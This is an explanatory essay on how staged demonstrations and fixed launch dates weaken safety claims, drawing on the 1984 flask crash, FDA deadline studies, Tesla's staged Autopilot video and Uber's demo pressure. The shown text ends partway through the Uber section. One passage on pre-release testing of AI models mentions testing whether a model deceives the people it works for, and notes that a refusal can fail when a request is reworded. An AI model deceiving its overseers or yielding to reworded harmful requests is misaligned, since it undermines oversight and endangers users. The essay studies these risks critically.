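# How staged demonstrations and launch dates shape safety claims in AI development

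## What is a staged demonstration, and how does it differ from a safety test?

In a staged demonstration, a technology's makers show it under conditions they have arranged so that it is likely or certain to succeed, whether or not they tell the audience how. Companies stage demonstrations to win customers, investors and press coverage, often before they have finished testing the product. A demonstration usually supports a capability claim, which is a statement that a system can do something, such as drive a car across a city without a human driver or unload a dishwasher. People who watch tend to also believe that the system is safe to use. That is a safety claim, a statement that a system will not cause unacceptable harm under stated conditions, and it needs a different kind of evidence.

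A fixed date is a launch or demonstration date that a company sets before it has the safety evidence and cannot move without serious consequences. Staging and fixed dates often occur together because a company that has booked a hall and invited the press needs something that works on the day.

Staged demonstrations have a long history. The American Sociological Association Culture Section's *New Book Summary* (2021) of Claude Rosental's *The Demonstration Society* lists Renaissance machine theatres, seventeenth-century public demonstrations of natural philosophy and nineteenth-century magic lantern shows among the forerunners of the modern demo. By the 1980s, "Demo or die!" was a common phrase at the MIT Media Lab, as Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023) note in *Tech | Demo*, an essay collection on technology demonstrations.

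### Four ways to stage a showing

The most common technique is to control the setting. The makers choose the room, the task or the route. Tesla chose the route for a 2016 video of a car driving itself. In his chapter for Eckel and colleagues, the sociologist Rosental describes a good example he watched at an investment conference in Jerusalem in 2020. A start-up, which he calls by the pseudonym Serenity, had turned a Wi-Fi box into a radar that could follow people's movements at home. In a demo lasting 3 minutes and 9 seconds, an actor playing John, aged 80, walked to a sofa, sat down, got up and fell over. Screens showed a red dot tracking him, then an alert on his son's phone and an automatic call for an ambulance.

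The founder remarked that John looked young for his age, so the audience must have known he was acting. But the scene had one resident and no pets, although the founder had said in his pitch that the radar could count the people in a room and tell a human from an animal. Rosental notes that the demo showed few of the product's features. The founder's commentary, which Rosental transcribes, includes no figures for missed falls or false alarms, and a family deciding whether to rely on the device would want both.

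Hidden human control, in which a person does some of the work and the audience credits the machine, is harder to spot. In robotics this usually means teleoperation, the control of a robot or vehicle by a person at a distance. In software, Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, described a practice known as incremental simulation in *On the Function, Design, Execution, and Care of Demos* (1975). A person plays the missing parts of an unfinished system so that the whole performance can be shown from the start, and does less as the programmers build those parts. Newell thought this a legitimate way to work, but he also asked at what point anyone could call such a system operational, and left the question open.

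A team can also choose among many takes. If it films twenty attempts and publishes the one that worked, the footage is real, but viewers don't see the other nineteen attempts and can't tell how often the system works.

Editing goes further, because it can combine pieces of several attempts into a performance that no machine ever gave. Newell observed that in most films of computers at work, what looked like a single performance "never existed as an actual run". He made an exception for a film about Hearsay-I, an early speech-recognition program, in which everything that looked like one run was one run. He called this a hidden feature, and viewers had no way to tell that the film hadn't been spliced.

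Staging is not dishonest in itself. Newell told his colleagues to freeze the demo system in a saved version, test it thoroughly and start it from scratch shortly before the visitors came, which is ordinary good practice. He sorted fakes into three kinds: stored output that appears to be live, a live run that shows nothing a printout could not have shown, and a real system running in a partly fake environment. He thought there were plenty of legitimate reasons for all three, provided that viewers were clearly told about the fakery. A robotics firm that prints "teleoperated, four times normal speed" across its video meets that standard. Viewers can still learn about the robot's hands and joints, and they know not to draw conclusions about its judgement.

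Staging misleads when knowing how the makers prepared the demonstration would change the audience's opinion of the system. Some of Newell's other advice can mislead in this way. He recommended that demonstrators appear relaxed and simply go to work on the system, because visible preparations make visitors think that getting it to run is a big deal. Sometimes it is, and a relaxed demonstrator then gives them the wrong impression. As a partial remedy, he wanted visitors to leave with a fact sheet that put the qualifications next to the performance figures, since speakers tend to gloss over the qualifications.

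### A train, a flask and an airplane

In 1988 Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, distinguished experiments from demonstrations by what the people in charge know beforehand. Experimenters do not know the result, while demonstrators have arranged it or have done enough work in private to be nearly certain of it. Demonstrators hold the event to convince other people. Spectators may be unable to tell which one they are watching. Collins's examples were two deliberate crashes, one British and one American.

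The British demonstration concerned spent nuclear fuel. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state body that ran most of Britain's nuclear power stations, moved the fuel by rail in steel containers called flasks, and many people disliked the idea. On 17 July 1984, on a test track in Leicestershire, the Board crashed a 140-tonne locomotive with three carriages into a 48-tonne flask at about 100 miles an hour. Guests had box lunches, viewing stands and a running commentary, and millions of people saw the crash on television. The flask had been pressurised to 100 pounds per square inch and lost 0.29 pounds per square inch, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020). Collins and Pinch's *Crash!* (2002) quotes the Board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, telling the cameras straight afterwards that people who still had doubts were "not going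 to be convinced by anything".

The guests' brochure in the Central Electricity Generating Board's *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984) described the crash as "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise", though it would yield some data. It said the Board had staged the crash because MPs, trade unionists and councillors had complained that the case for the flasks was not getting across. Tests on scale models had already given the Board "total confidence" that the flask would survive undamaged. Engineers had calculated the collision in advance to thousandths of a second, predicting that the force on the flask would peak after 50 milliseconds and that everything would be at rest after five seconds.

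They had also calculated that such a collision would put only about half as much peak force on the flask as the international standard impact test, a nine-metre drop onto an unyielding target. The Board had carried out that drop with a full-size flask in March 1984. Millions of people watched the train crash, and Marshall presented it as conclusive, although it was the less severe of the two impacts.

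A single event can fall on both sides of Collins's line, as the March drop did. It too was public, and the Board meant it to reassure, but it also tested the prediction that small models would behave like the full-size flask. The engineers had relied on such models, and critics had asked whether they were an adequate substitute. If the results had differed widely, the Board would have had to rethink its whole method in public. The full-size flask recorded a peak of 164 g (g is the acceleration of gravity), against 151 g for the half-scale model and 156 g for the quarter-scale one. The gap between lid and body stayed well below two millimetres, a separation at which the seals had still held in leak tests.

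Collins's American case was the deliberate crash of an airplane to try out anti-misting kerosene, a jet fuel meant to resist fire. Of the two crashes together, Collins and Pinch, in *The Golem at Large*, write that the conclusions about safety "were less clear than they appeared". They offer two ideas that help to explain why. What they call the evidential context of a test is the problem that people take it to address, and the same result can look good or bad depending on that problem. The flask's survival answered the question of whether a flask could withstand that locomotive at that speed. Whether it is safe to move spent fuel around the country is a wider question, which also takes in fires, careless loading and flasks that have seen years of service. (The flask in the March drop had seen none.)

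Their other idea, the experimenter's regress, is that nobody can be sure a test was done properly without already knowing the right result. People who test AI models face this problem every week. When a model fails to write working attack software, the testers have to decide whether it lacks the ability or whether they prompted it badly.

### What a safety claim has to contain

No one can check a claim like "This product is safe" until it specifies the conditions it covers, the level of harm that counts as unacceptable, the evidence, and the remaining uncertainty.

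The flask rules are an example of a safety test that regulators specified carefully. By the Central Electricity Generating Board's account, the International Atomic Energy Agency required a flask to withstand a one-metre fall onto a steel bar and a nine-metre fall onto the unyielding target, in whichever combination did the most damage, followed by half an hour in a fire at 800°C. A separate test put it under 15 metres of water for eight hours. To pass, a flask could release no more than a set amount of radioactivity. Operators could show this with tests on real flasks or models, with calculations, or with a mixture. The Board mostly did drop tests on models and then calculated the added effect of a fire.

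The Board acknowledged that the standard tests were meant to be at least as damaging as real accidents, not to reproduce them. How well they achieve that is a matter of judgement. The Board also put the chance of a serious accident to a flask at one in ten million years. That estimate rests entirely on reasoning about events that have not happened, and no train crash could confirm or refute it.

Leaving out the uncertainty can greatly change a claim. Collins and Pinch trace the official success rate of the Patriot, the American missile that was supposed to shoot down Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. The rate began at 100 per cent and fell to 60 as government agencies looked more carefully. It then fell to 25 per cent "with confidence" and 9 per cent "with complete confidence", and by a congressional hearing in April 1992 it was close to zero. The rate depended on how much certainty was required.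 The low figures count only the Scuds that investigators could be confident a Patriot had destroyed, so they do not show that the Patriots missed.

A capability claim is much easier to support than a safety claim. If a radar detects one fall, and nobody has secretly pressed a button, it can detect a fall. Safety depends on failures, which may be rare, and a single success reveals very little about rare events. A system that fails once in a thousand uses has a 99.9% chance of getting through a single showing, and even a long run of trials without a failure gives only a loose upper bound on the failure rate. A failure on stage is more informative, at least about absolute claims. The supposedly bullet-proof glass of Tesla's Cybertruck broke at its presentation in 2019, which Eckel and colleagues use to illustrate the risk in every live demo. But people who stage demonstrations work hard to avoid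 producing this kind of evidence.

The flask engineers could fairly conclude a lot from one drop because it confirmed, by a wide margin, a physical theory they could use to predict how the steel would behave in other falls. Developers of AI models have no comparable theory. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when someone rewords it, and developers can't use a half-scale version to predict which wording will get it to comply. They have to test widely instead, which takes time.

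### How a frontier AI model reaches the public

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Their developers follow roughly the same steps before each release, although the steps overlap and companies differ in how much they do at each.

The developer first trains the model by adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, initially using a huge amount of text and other data, then using examples and scored tasks that turn it into a useful assistant. Along the way, the company saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Training often overruns because hardware breaks or a new version turns out worse than the last. If the launch date doesn't move, the delay leaves less time for the later steps, most of which are about safety.

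The checkpoints matter because testers usually cannot wait for the finished model, so they start on an earlier version while training continues. More training can change a model's abilities and behavior, so findings about the earlier version only partly apply to the released one. If the team has time, it repeats the important tests on the final checkpoint. Otherwise, it has to argue that the differences are small.

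Pre-release evaluation is the testing of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it. Testers check, for example, whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives the people it works for. Company staff do most of this testing. Some companies also give access to outside assessors, and a few people have proposed embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with access to its models, records and staff. Good testing is slow, partly because of the regress that Collins and Pinch describe. Nobody can say that a model lacks an ability until someone has seriously tried to bring it out, with better prompts, extra tools and sometimes further training. This work is easy to cut when time runs short, and the predictable result is that testers miss abilities that patient users later find.

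The results go to an internal review, which compares them with the developer's safety framework. Most leading developers have one, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. The review amounts to a release gate if a named person or body can stop the release when the model does not meet set conditions. By this stage the company may have briefed customers, reserved computing capacity and promised investors a release date. A plainly alarming result would probably still stop the release. Ambiguous results are more worrying because reviewers can interpret them either way, and only the favorable interpretation lets the company release on schedule.

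Meanwhile, staff write the system card (or model card, at some companies), the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually at launch. It does for a model roughly what Newell wanted his fact sheet to do for a demo. Staff are often still writing it while tests are running, and if the launch date is fixed, they have to omit the unfinished tests, describe them vaguely, or publish the card after the model. Outsiders then find it hard to tell a test the company skipped from one it ran but didn't report.

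The launch normally includes a staged demonstration, with examples the company has picked and charts of the model's best scores. A cautious developer can still limit the damage from a rushed test by opening the model to a small group first, or by running it only on its own servers, where the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. A company that publishes the model's weights (the files that let anyone run a copy) loses that option because it cannot recall them, and a test postponed until after the launch can no longer affect the decision to release.

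## How does a fixed date change a safety decision?

A launch date changes a safety decision mainly by giving the company more to lose from a delay. Before announcing a date, a company that tests for an extra month loses a month of sales. After the announcement, it also loses the booked hall, the goodwill of customers who planned around the launch, and perhaps part of its share price.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, describe a dilemma that deadlines create for government agencies and that companies also face. Anyone can see that a team has missed a deadline, and the penalty follows quickly. If the team meets the deadline by making a poor decision, the damage is uncertain and hard to measure, and may take years to appear. A manager who cares about both the deadline and the quality of the decision will still feel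 more pressure to meet the deadline.

When a project runs late, testing is usually cut short because it comes last. Suppose a team plans twenty weeks to build a product and eight to test it, but building takes twenty-five. If the launch date holds, only three weeks remain for testing, so a 25% overrun in building has cut testing time by more than 60%. The team could drop some features instead, unless the company has already promised them.

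Before a company sets a launch date, the people who want to launch have to show that the product is safe. Once the company has arranged everything else around the date, the burden of proof has usually moved to the people who want to wait, and they need testing time to show that the product is unsafe.

### A rule for launching or waiting

A fixed date can change a safety decision by increasing what a company loses from delay. Suppose a company launches whenever the chance of a serious flaw, multiplied by the harm the flaw would do, is less than the loss from delay. Its engineers put the chance at 5% and the harm at 100, in whatever units the company uses for money and reputation, so the expected harm is 5. If the loss from delay is 3, the company waits. If announcing a date raises that loss to 10, the company launches, even though its engineers have learned nothing new about the product.

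Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, derive a rule of this kind for drug regulators. In their model a regulator gains R from approving a drug and loses C if the drug turns out to be unsafe, with C larger than R. Write q for the chance that it is unsafe. Approving at once is worth R − qC on average. Waiting costs d, but the regulator then learns the truth and approves only a safe drug, so waiting is worth (1 − q)R − d. Approving at once is the better choice when

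q(C − R) < d.

The "harm" of 100 in the example is therefore C − R, the loss from a bad product minus what the company gains by launching it.

In the model, the regulator also rejects a drug immediately when (1 − q)R is less than d, because the drug is so unlikely to be safe that investigating is not worth the delay. With R at 100, C at 200 and a delay cost of 3, the regulator approves any drug with less than a 3% chance of being unsafe, rejects any above 97%, and investigates the rest. At a delay cost of 10, those limits become 10% and 90%. Immediate approvals and rejections both become more common, and the extra approvals are all of drugs that the regulator would otherwise have investigated. The average quality of approved drugs falls even though the drugs submitted are no worse than before.

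People under pressure seem to rush approvals much more than rejections. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because everyone can count approvals, while no one sees the injuries that a rejection prevented. Drug companies and patients also complain about rejections immediately. A company in the last weeks before its own launch has even less reason to abandon the product, so the lower threshold for approval matters most in its case.

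Weighing delay against risk is reasonable. If people are dying for want of a drug, a regulator should accept more doubt about it. But a company using this rule can count a cancelled press event as a loss from delay, just as a regulator counts a patient's lost month. It may also count only the harm it expects to pay for. Suppose a launch has a 5% chance of causing a harm of 100, so the expected harm is 5. If four-fifths of that harm would fall on other people and the company ignores their share, it counts an expected harm of only 1 and launches even to avoid a loss of 3 from delay.

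The threshold for launching determines who bears the burden of proof. When the loss from delay is 3, the 5% risk estimate is too high, and the people who want to launch must find evidence to bring it below 3%. When the loss from delay is 10, the same estimate is low enough, and anyone who objects must find evidence before the launch that the risk is at least double what the engineers think.

### What a clean run proves

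Testers often find no failures, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many trials they ran. If trials are independent and each has the same probability p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

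After a single clean run, the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%, so testers know almost nothing. Ten clean runs bring it down to 26%, a hundred to 3%, and three hundred to 1%. To show a failure rate below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 clean runs. At ten minutes a run, that takes three weeks around the clock. If a launch date leaves them one week, they can do a thousand runs, and the bound triples to 0.3%. The system may be no worse, but the testers can't show that it fails less than once in a thousand runs.

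One failure in three hundred runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If the engineers then fix the fault, strictly speaking the count of runs restarts at zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system. Two days before a launch, they may be strongly tempted to blame the test equipment and leave the failure out.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three hundred trips along one street on one dry afternoon are closer to a single trial repeated than to three hundred independent trials, and they provide no bound for driving in snow. The same is true for a chatbot that has refused the same dangerous request, worded the same way, three hundred times.

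Published footage is even weaker evidence, because its makers choose what to publish. If a system succeeds 30% of the time, a team that films ten attempts has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting at least one clean take. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the chance is still about 65%. A viewer who knows that a clip shows the only attempt can at least rule out failure rates above 95%. If the clip might be the best of ten attempts, the viewer can rule out only failure rates above 99.5%.

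### What a lost week costs

Repeated trials measure how often a system fails in known conditions. Testers also search for flaws that nobody has thought of, and for this they mostly need time. In the simplest model, testers have the same chance of finding a given flaw each day. If a flaw takes 60 days to find on average, the chance of finding it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/60), which is 11% for seven days and 95% for 180 days. People who tested OpenAI's models have told reporters about testing periods ranging from roughly a week to six months.

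The launch rule can include the test results. Before testing, the engineers put the chance that the product has a serious flaw at 5%. The testers might then search for a while and find nothing.

| Days of testing | Chance of finding the flaw, if it exists | Chance that a flaw remains after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 11% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 60 | 63% | 1.9% |
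| 180 | 95% | 0.3% |

Testers may report "we found no serious problems" after a week of testing or after six months, but after only a week that finding should barely change anyone's mind.

On these figures, a reasonable manager may also refuse a short postponement. Waiting settles the question in the drug regulators' model, but here an extra week catches the flaw only 11% of the time, so it removes just 0.55 of the 5 units of expected harm. If a week's delay costs 1 unit, the company does better by its own arithmetic to launch immediately, and a longer delay at that rate would be even worse. But if a week had cost only 0.1 before the company announced the date, six months of testing would have cost about 2.6 units and removed 4.75. The company made its real safety decision when it chose the date, perhaps before the testers had seen the product.

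More testers can make up for some of the lost time. If ten teams work independently at the same pace, they find the flaw ten times as fast, and their chance of finding it within a week rises from 11% to 69%. About 26 such teams would do in a week what one does in 180 days. Real teams tend to try the same obvious things first, so the true gain is smaller. Automated tests can run far faster than people, but however fast they run, they can find only the types of flaw that someone has thought to test for.

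Some flaws take time to appear, however many people are testing. An implant that corrodes after two months in the body will pass every one-week test. The constant rate is also a simplification. Testers may find easy flaws in the first few days and then go weeks without finding anything, or they may start slowly and improve as they learn how the system behaves. The calculation also leaves out the time engineers need to fix a flaw and check that the fix has not caused another.

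### Deadlines at the American drug regulator

The best measurements of how people behave under real deadlines come from drug approval, because regulators record the date of every decision and then collect reports of harm for years afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limits for reviewing new drugs before 1992. That year Congress let it charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted targets of six months for reviewing priority drugs, mostly those for patients without a good alternative, and twelve months for ordinary drugs (ten since 1997).

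The targets were not legally binding, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The FDA had a financial reason to meet the targets. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million it was spending on new drug reviews, and Carpenter and colleagues point out that missing the targets could put tens of millions of dollars at risk.

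There is strong evidence that the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. Using data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, Carpenter and colleagues estimated, for each month of review, the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. For priority drugs under the new system, this chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines, the chance of approval in the sixth month had been unusually low. For ordinary drugs, the chance peaked in the twelfth month under the twelve-month deadline and in the tenth month under the ten-month deadline. The drugs themselves are unlikely to explain the peak, since it moved when the deadline changed.

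Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn made the first serious attempt to test whether the last-minute approvals were worse in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They reported that 14% of the near-deadline drugs later left the market for safety reasons or needed a black-box warning, the strongest warning an American drug label can carry, compared with 3% of the rest.

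The FDA answered almost immediately that its staff could not reproduce the numbers, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported the next day. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline anyway. In July Carpenter published a correction, conceding that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings but saying that the FDA's own records were missing many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new rates as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

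The correction reduced the difference from almost fivefold to threefold but didn't change its direction. About 13 drugs in the near-deadline group had serious problems, compared with 11 in the other group, so a few disputed warnings can change the result a lot. The two sides evidently also counted deadlines differently, since near-deadline drugs made up only 28% of Carpenter's corrected sample, while Throckmorton described a vast majority.

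The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues was a second attempt, with 337 drugs. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with all others, adjusting for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the manufacturer's experience. The near-deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Safety alerts were also more common. The standard errors give 95% ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the study is reasonably good evidence that there was some difference in its sample but very poor evidence of how large the difference was.

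A rush could plausibly squeeze the end of a review, when the FDA may consult a panel of outside advisers and settles the wording of the label, including the doses and warnings. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that deadlines were doing this. Carpenter and colleagues found that fewer drugs went before an advisory panel under the deadline system than before it. Near-deadline drugs also seemed less likely to get a panel, although this result was statistically significant in only one of their two models. Even when approving a drug is the right decision, it can do avoidable harm if doctors receive a poor label.

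FDA economists continued to object. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they regarded as clear errors in the 2012 data, added factors that the earlier analysis had left out, and concluded that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". A later FDA team, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), reached a similar conclusion using the agency's internal database. Their paper, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, followed 219 drugs, of which 30 later received boxed warnings and 11 left the market for safety reasons. How close the approval came to the agency's target date did not predict either outcome, as Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Officials*. With so few events, though, an analysis can easily miss a moderate effect.

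In the same year, researchers outside the agency again found a link. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covered all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent after near-deadline approvals (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). The study defined safety problems more broadly than the FDA team did, counting official safety communications, which made up nearly half of its 123 events. It also included biological products, while the FDA team looked only at small-molecule drugs. Either difference could explain some of the disagreement. All these studies cover overlapping years and many of the same drugs, so they don't independently confirm or refute one another.

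Downing and colleagues also found that drugs with reviews shorter than 200 days had fewer than half as many safety problems as other drugs, so speed alone does not seem to cause the problems. Reviewers may approve the straightforward drugs early and argue about the doubtful ones until the deadline. If so, near-deadline drugs would have more problems even without any rushing, because they were riskier to begin with. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for some signs of this, such as novelty, but their data did not include reviewers' private doubts.

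### The December rush

Cohen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying dates unrelated to any individual drug. As far as they could tell, none of the regulators had a quota for the calendar year, and the FDA reports its output by a fiscal year that ends in September. Yet December accounted for 15% of American approvals between 1980 and 2016 and 21% of approvals in a sample from Europe and Asia, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across months. Approvals also bunched at the ends of months. They rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the West. The most natural explanation is that people like to finish pending work before a break.

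Drugs that regulators approved in December later drew about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same diseases from the same years. The 95% interval is about 6% to 32% for Europe and zero to about 50% for the United States, so the American result is borderline on its own. The gap was wider in years when December had an unusually large share of approvals, as one would expect if workload were the cause.

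Cohen and colleagues checked several other explanations. One was that manufacturers time their riskiest submissions to reach tired reviewers in December. But American drugs whose normal review period would have ended in December had no more adverse reports than others, so the problem seems to arise with the drugs the FDA actually approved that month. Those drugs were also no more chemically novel than others. Popular drugs collect more reports, but the American difference remained after adjusting for the number of prescriptions.

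One of their checks came out less well than the main text suggests. American reviewers have no reason to hurry before Lunar New Year, and American drugs approved in the week before it had no clear increase in total adverse reports. But in an appendix table restricted to serious effects and deaths, those drugs had around 65% more reports, a statistically significant increase. An ordinary month-end rush might be part of the reason, since Lunar New Year often falls close to the end of January. The method may also sometimes produce false positives. The Thanksgiving estimate raises a similar suspicion, because drugs approved in the week before it had more than twice as many reports as others. That is a large increase to attribute to a week's haste, and it could easily come from a few heavily reported drugs.

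Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed December reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. The lower figure starts from 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 adverse reports for a typical drug. They count 20% of those reports as excess and assume that 7.6% of the excess reports are deaths. This calculation treats every excess report as a harm that more careful review would have prevented. But a report records only a suspicion that a drug was responsible, so the total is better read as a sign that even a small effect would matter than as a count of deaths. They also could not measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner.

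The proposed remedies are modest. One would cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months. The other would keep drugs approved in December off the market until the regulator had reviewed them again in January.

### From a regulator to a company

The bunching of decisions almost certainly also happens at companies. Cohen and colleagues cite similar surges in corporate sales, patent approvals, court rulings and government spending. The effect on safety is less certain, even for drugs, and its size could be quite different for a company launching its own product.

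Two differences suggest that a fixed date could do more damage at a company than at a regulator. First, the people who set a company's launch date also profit from meeting it, whereas an FDA reviewer doesn't sell the drug. Second, a drug manufacturer has usually spent years on human trials by the time it applies, so a deadline shortens the FDA's review but doesn't change the evidence. When a company sets its own launch date, running late can reduce the testing itself.

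Other differences point the opposite way. A chief executive can move a date that the company chose, whereas the FDA could not rewrite its agreement with Congress and the industry. A company also risks losing customers and paying damages if its product hurts people. It can often fix software within hours of learning about a flaw, while the drugs that faced safety actions in Downing and colleagues' sample had been on sale for a median of 4.2 years before the first one.

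Being able to move a date may not remove the pressure to meet it. Drug approvals surge as December 31 approaches, even though reviewers face no formal penalty for missing that date. A company that has sold tickets to its launch has a much stronger reason to hurry than those reviewers do.

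## What happened when self-driving cars were prepared for show?

Car companies prepare demonstrations on public roads, where other people share the risk. Two well-documented cases are a video Tesla published in 2016 and a ride Uber's engineers were preparing for their chief executive when one of their cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

### Tesla's 2016 video

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a Model X driving through California streets with no input from the man in the driver's seat. Gizmodo's *Tesla Employee Testifies Autopilot Video Was Actually Staged* describes how he gets out at the end and the car circles the parking lot and parallel parks without him. An opening caption said that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that the car drove itself with "no human input at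 all".

Nearly six years later, Ashok Elluswamy, the director of software for Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, explained under oath how the company had made the video. He was testifying in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla crashed in Mountain View, California, in 2018. According to a Reuters story that Claims Journal carried in January 2023, Elluswamy said the team had used 3D mapping on a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. He said that drivers took over during test runs, and that a test car hit a fence in Tesla's lot when the team tried to show the car parking with nobody in it.

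Elluswamy was asked whether the video showed what a production car could do at the time, and he answered, "It does not." Customers' Autopilot could not stop at a red light or pull away when it turned green. He said Tesla had meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system", not what it was selling in 2016. The *New York Times* had reported in 2021 that Tesla had mapped the route and crashed a car, but its sources were anonymous. Elluswamy was the first Tesla employee to confirm how the company had made the video.

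He also said that the team had made it at Musk's request. *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video* (Stumpf, 2023) describes a Bloomberg report that Musk had overseen the project closely, including the wording of the caption. Musk reportedly asked engineers to hard-code some features, writing particular behavior into the software instead of having the car work out what to do, and intended to put some of them into production later. He reportedly told staff that the publicity would not present all this as something the car could already do, but the caption is in the present tense. Neither Musk nor Tesla responded to Reuters' request for comment.

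A company can reasonably use a film to show what it hopes to build. Unlike the truck start-up Nikola, which filmed an unpowered truck rolling down a hill, Tesla apparently had a car that could steer and brake itself on this route. By Newell's standard for fakery in demos, a caption saying "prototype, on a route we have mapped" would have been enough disclosure. Tesla's actual caption ruled out the interpretation that Elluswamy later offered.

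The caption also implied that the car didn't need a person to prevent crashes, since it said the person was there only for legal reasons. Tesla's own test records contradict this. The company told California regulators it had driven 550 miles in automated mode in the state in 2016. About 530 of those miles came in October, in the days before it released the video, and drivers had to take over roughly every 2.94 miles, by Stumpf's account. That is about 180 interventions.

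If interventions came at random at that rate, a ten-mile trip would have about a 3% chance of finishing without one. Over 530 miles, or 53 such trips, the chance of at least one trip without an intervention would be about 83%. The real odds depended on the length of the route and how much the engineers improved the software during the testing. Still, a team could plausibly have filmed a drive without interventions that month, even if the car needed them on most trips.

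It is much harder to say whether the video hurt anyone. Andrew McDevitt, the lawyer for Huang's widow, called it "obviously misleading". In 2020 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that Huang's distraction and Autopilot's limitations had probably caused his crash, and that Tesla's poor monitoring of drivers' attention had contributed. Huang may have trusted the car too much, but the findings don't show where that trust came from. Tesla told owners to keep their hands on the wheel, and its website said that its features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". Elluswamy testified that he saw no safety problem with Autopilot if drivers paid attention, but he conceded that inattentive drivers could fool the system into registering them as attentive.

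### Uber prepares a smooth ride

Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had more than 1,000 employees and tested its cars on public roads in three American states and Toronto. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in August 2017, considered closing it. According to *New York Times* reporting quoted by Boing Boing (2018), he came to believe that Uber needed it in the long term. But the Arizona team still saw his planned visit as a critical chance to show progress.

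For an investigation in late 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former Uber employees and read internal emails and meeting notes. It reported that leaders of the self-driving division feared Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project. They planned to take him on a ride around April 2018 and to hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year. Eric Meyhofer, who ran the division, liked to say that it needed to "sizzle". Morris (2018) reported in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that Uber also planned to open a self-driving taxi service in Arizona by December.

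Uber's self-driving cars were far from ready. They were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver, who takes over when the software goes wrong. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, had reported more than 5,500 miles per intervention in California in 2017, and General Motors had reported 1,200. Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride* cites these figures from the *New York Times*. The comparison is rough because the companies drove on different roads, but the gap is very large.

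The Arizona team wanted to give Khosrowshahi a ride with no interventions. One of Uber's test routes in Tempe, a city next to Phoenix, was an 11.2-mile loop. If interventions came at random, a car that met the 13-mile target would complete that loop without one about 42% of the time.

The events leading up to the crash began in September and October 2017, when Uber went from two people in each test car to one. Until then, a second person in the passenger seat had noted the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber fitted a tablet that made the notes easier to enter and gave the job to the safety driver. According to the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber said the change let it run more test cars. Some employees warned managers that a person alone might lose concentration over a long shift.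 An Uber spokesperson told Business Insider that the second employee had been there to collect feedback, not to keep the car safe (Matousek).

In November, Eric Hanson of the product team sent a document asking engineers to think about "rider-experience metrics". It allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at the year-end demonstration. Some engineers who had been fixing safety faults were aghast. Engineers can make an unreliable car ride more smoothly by having it respond to fewer of the things it detects, but it will then ignore some real objects.

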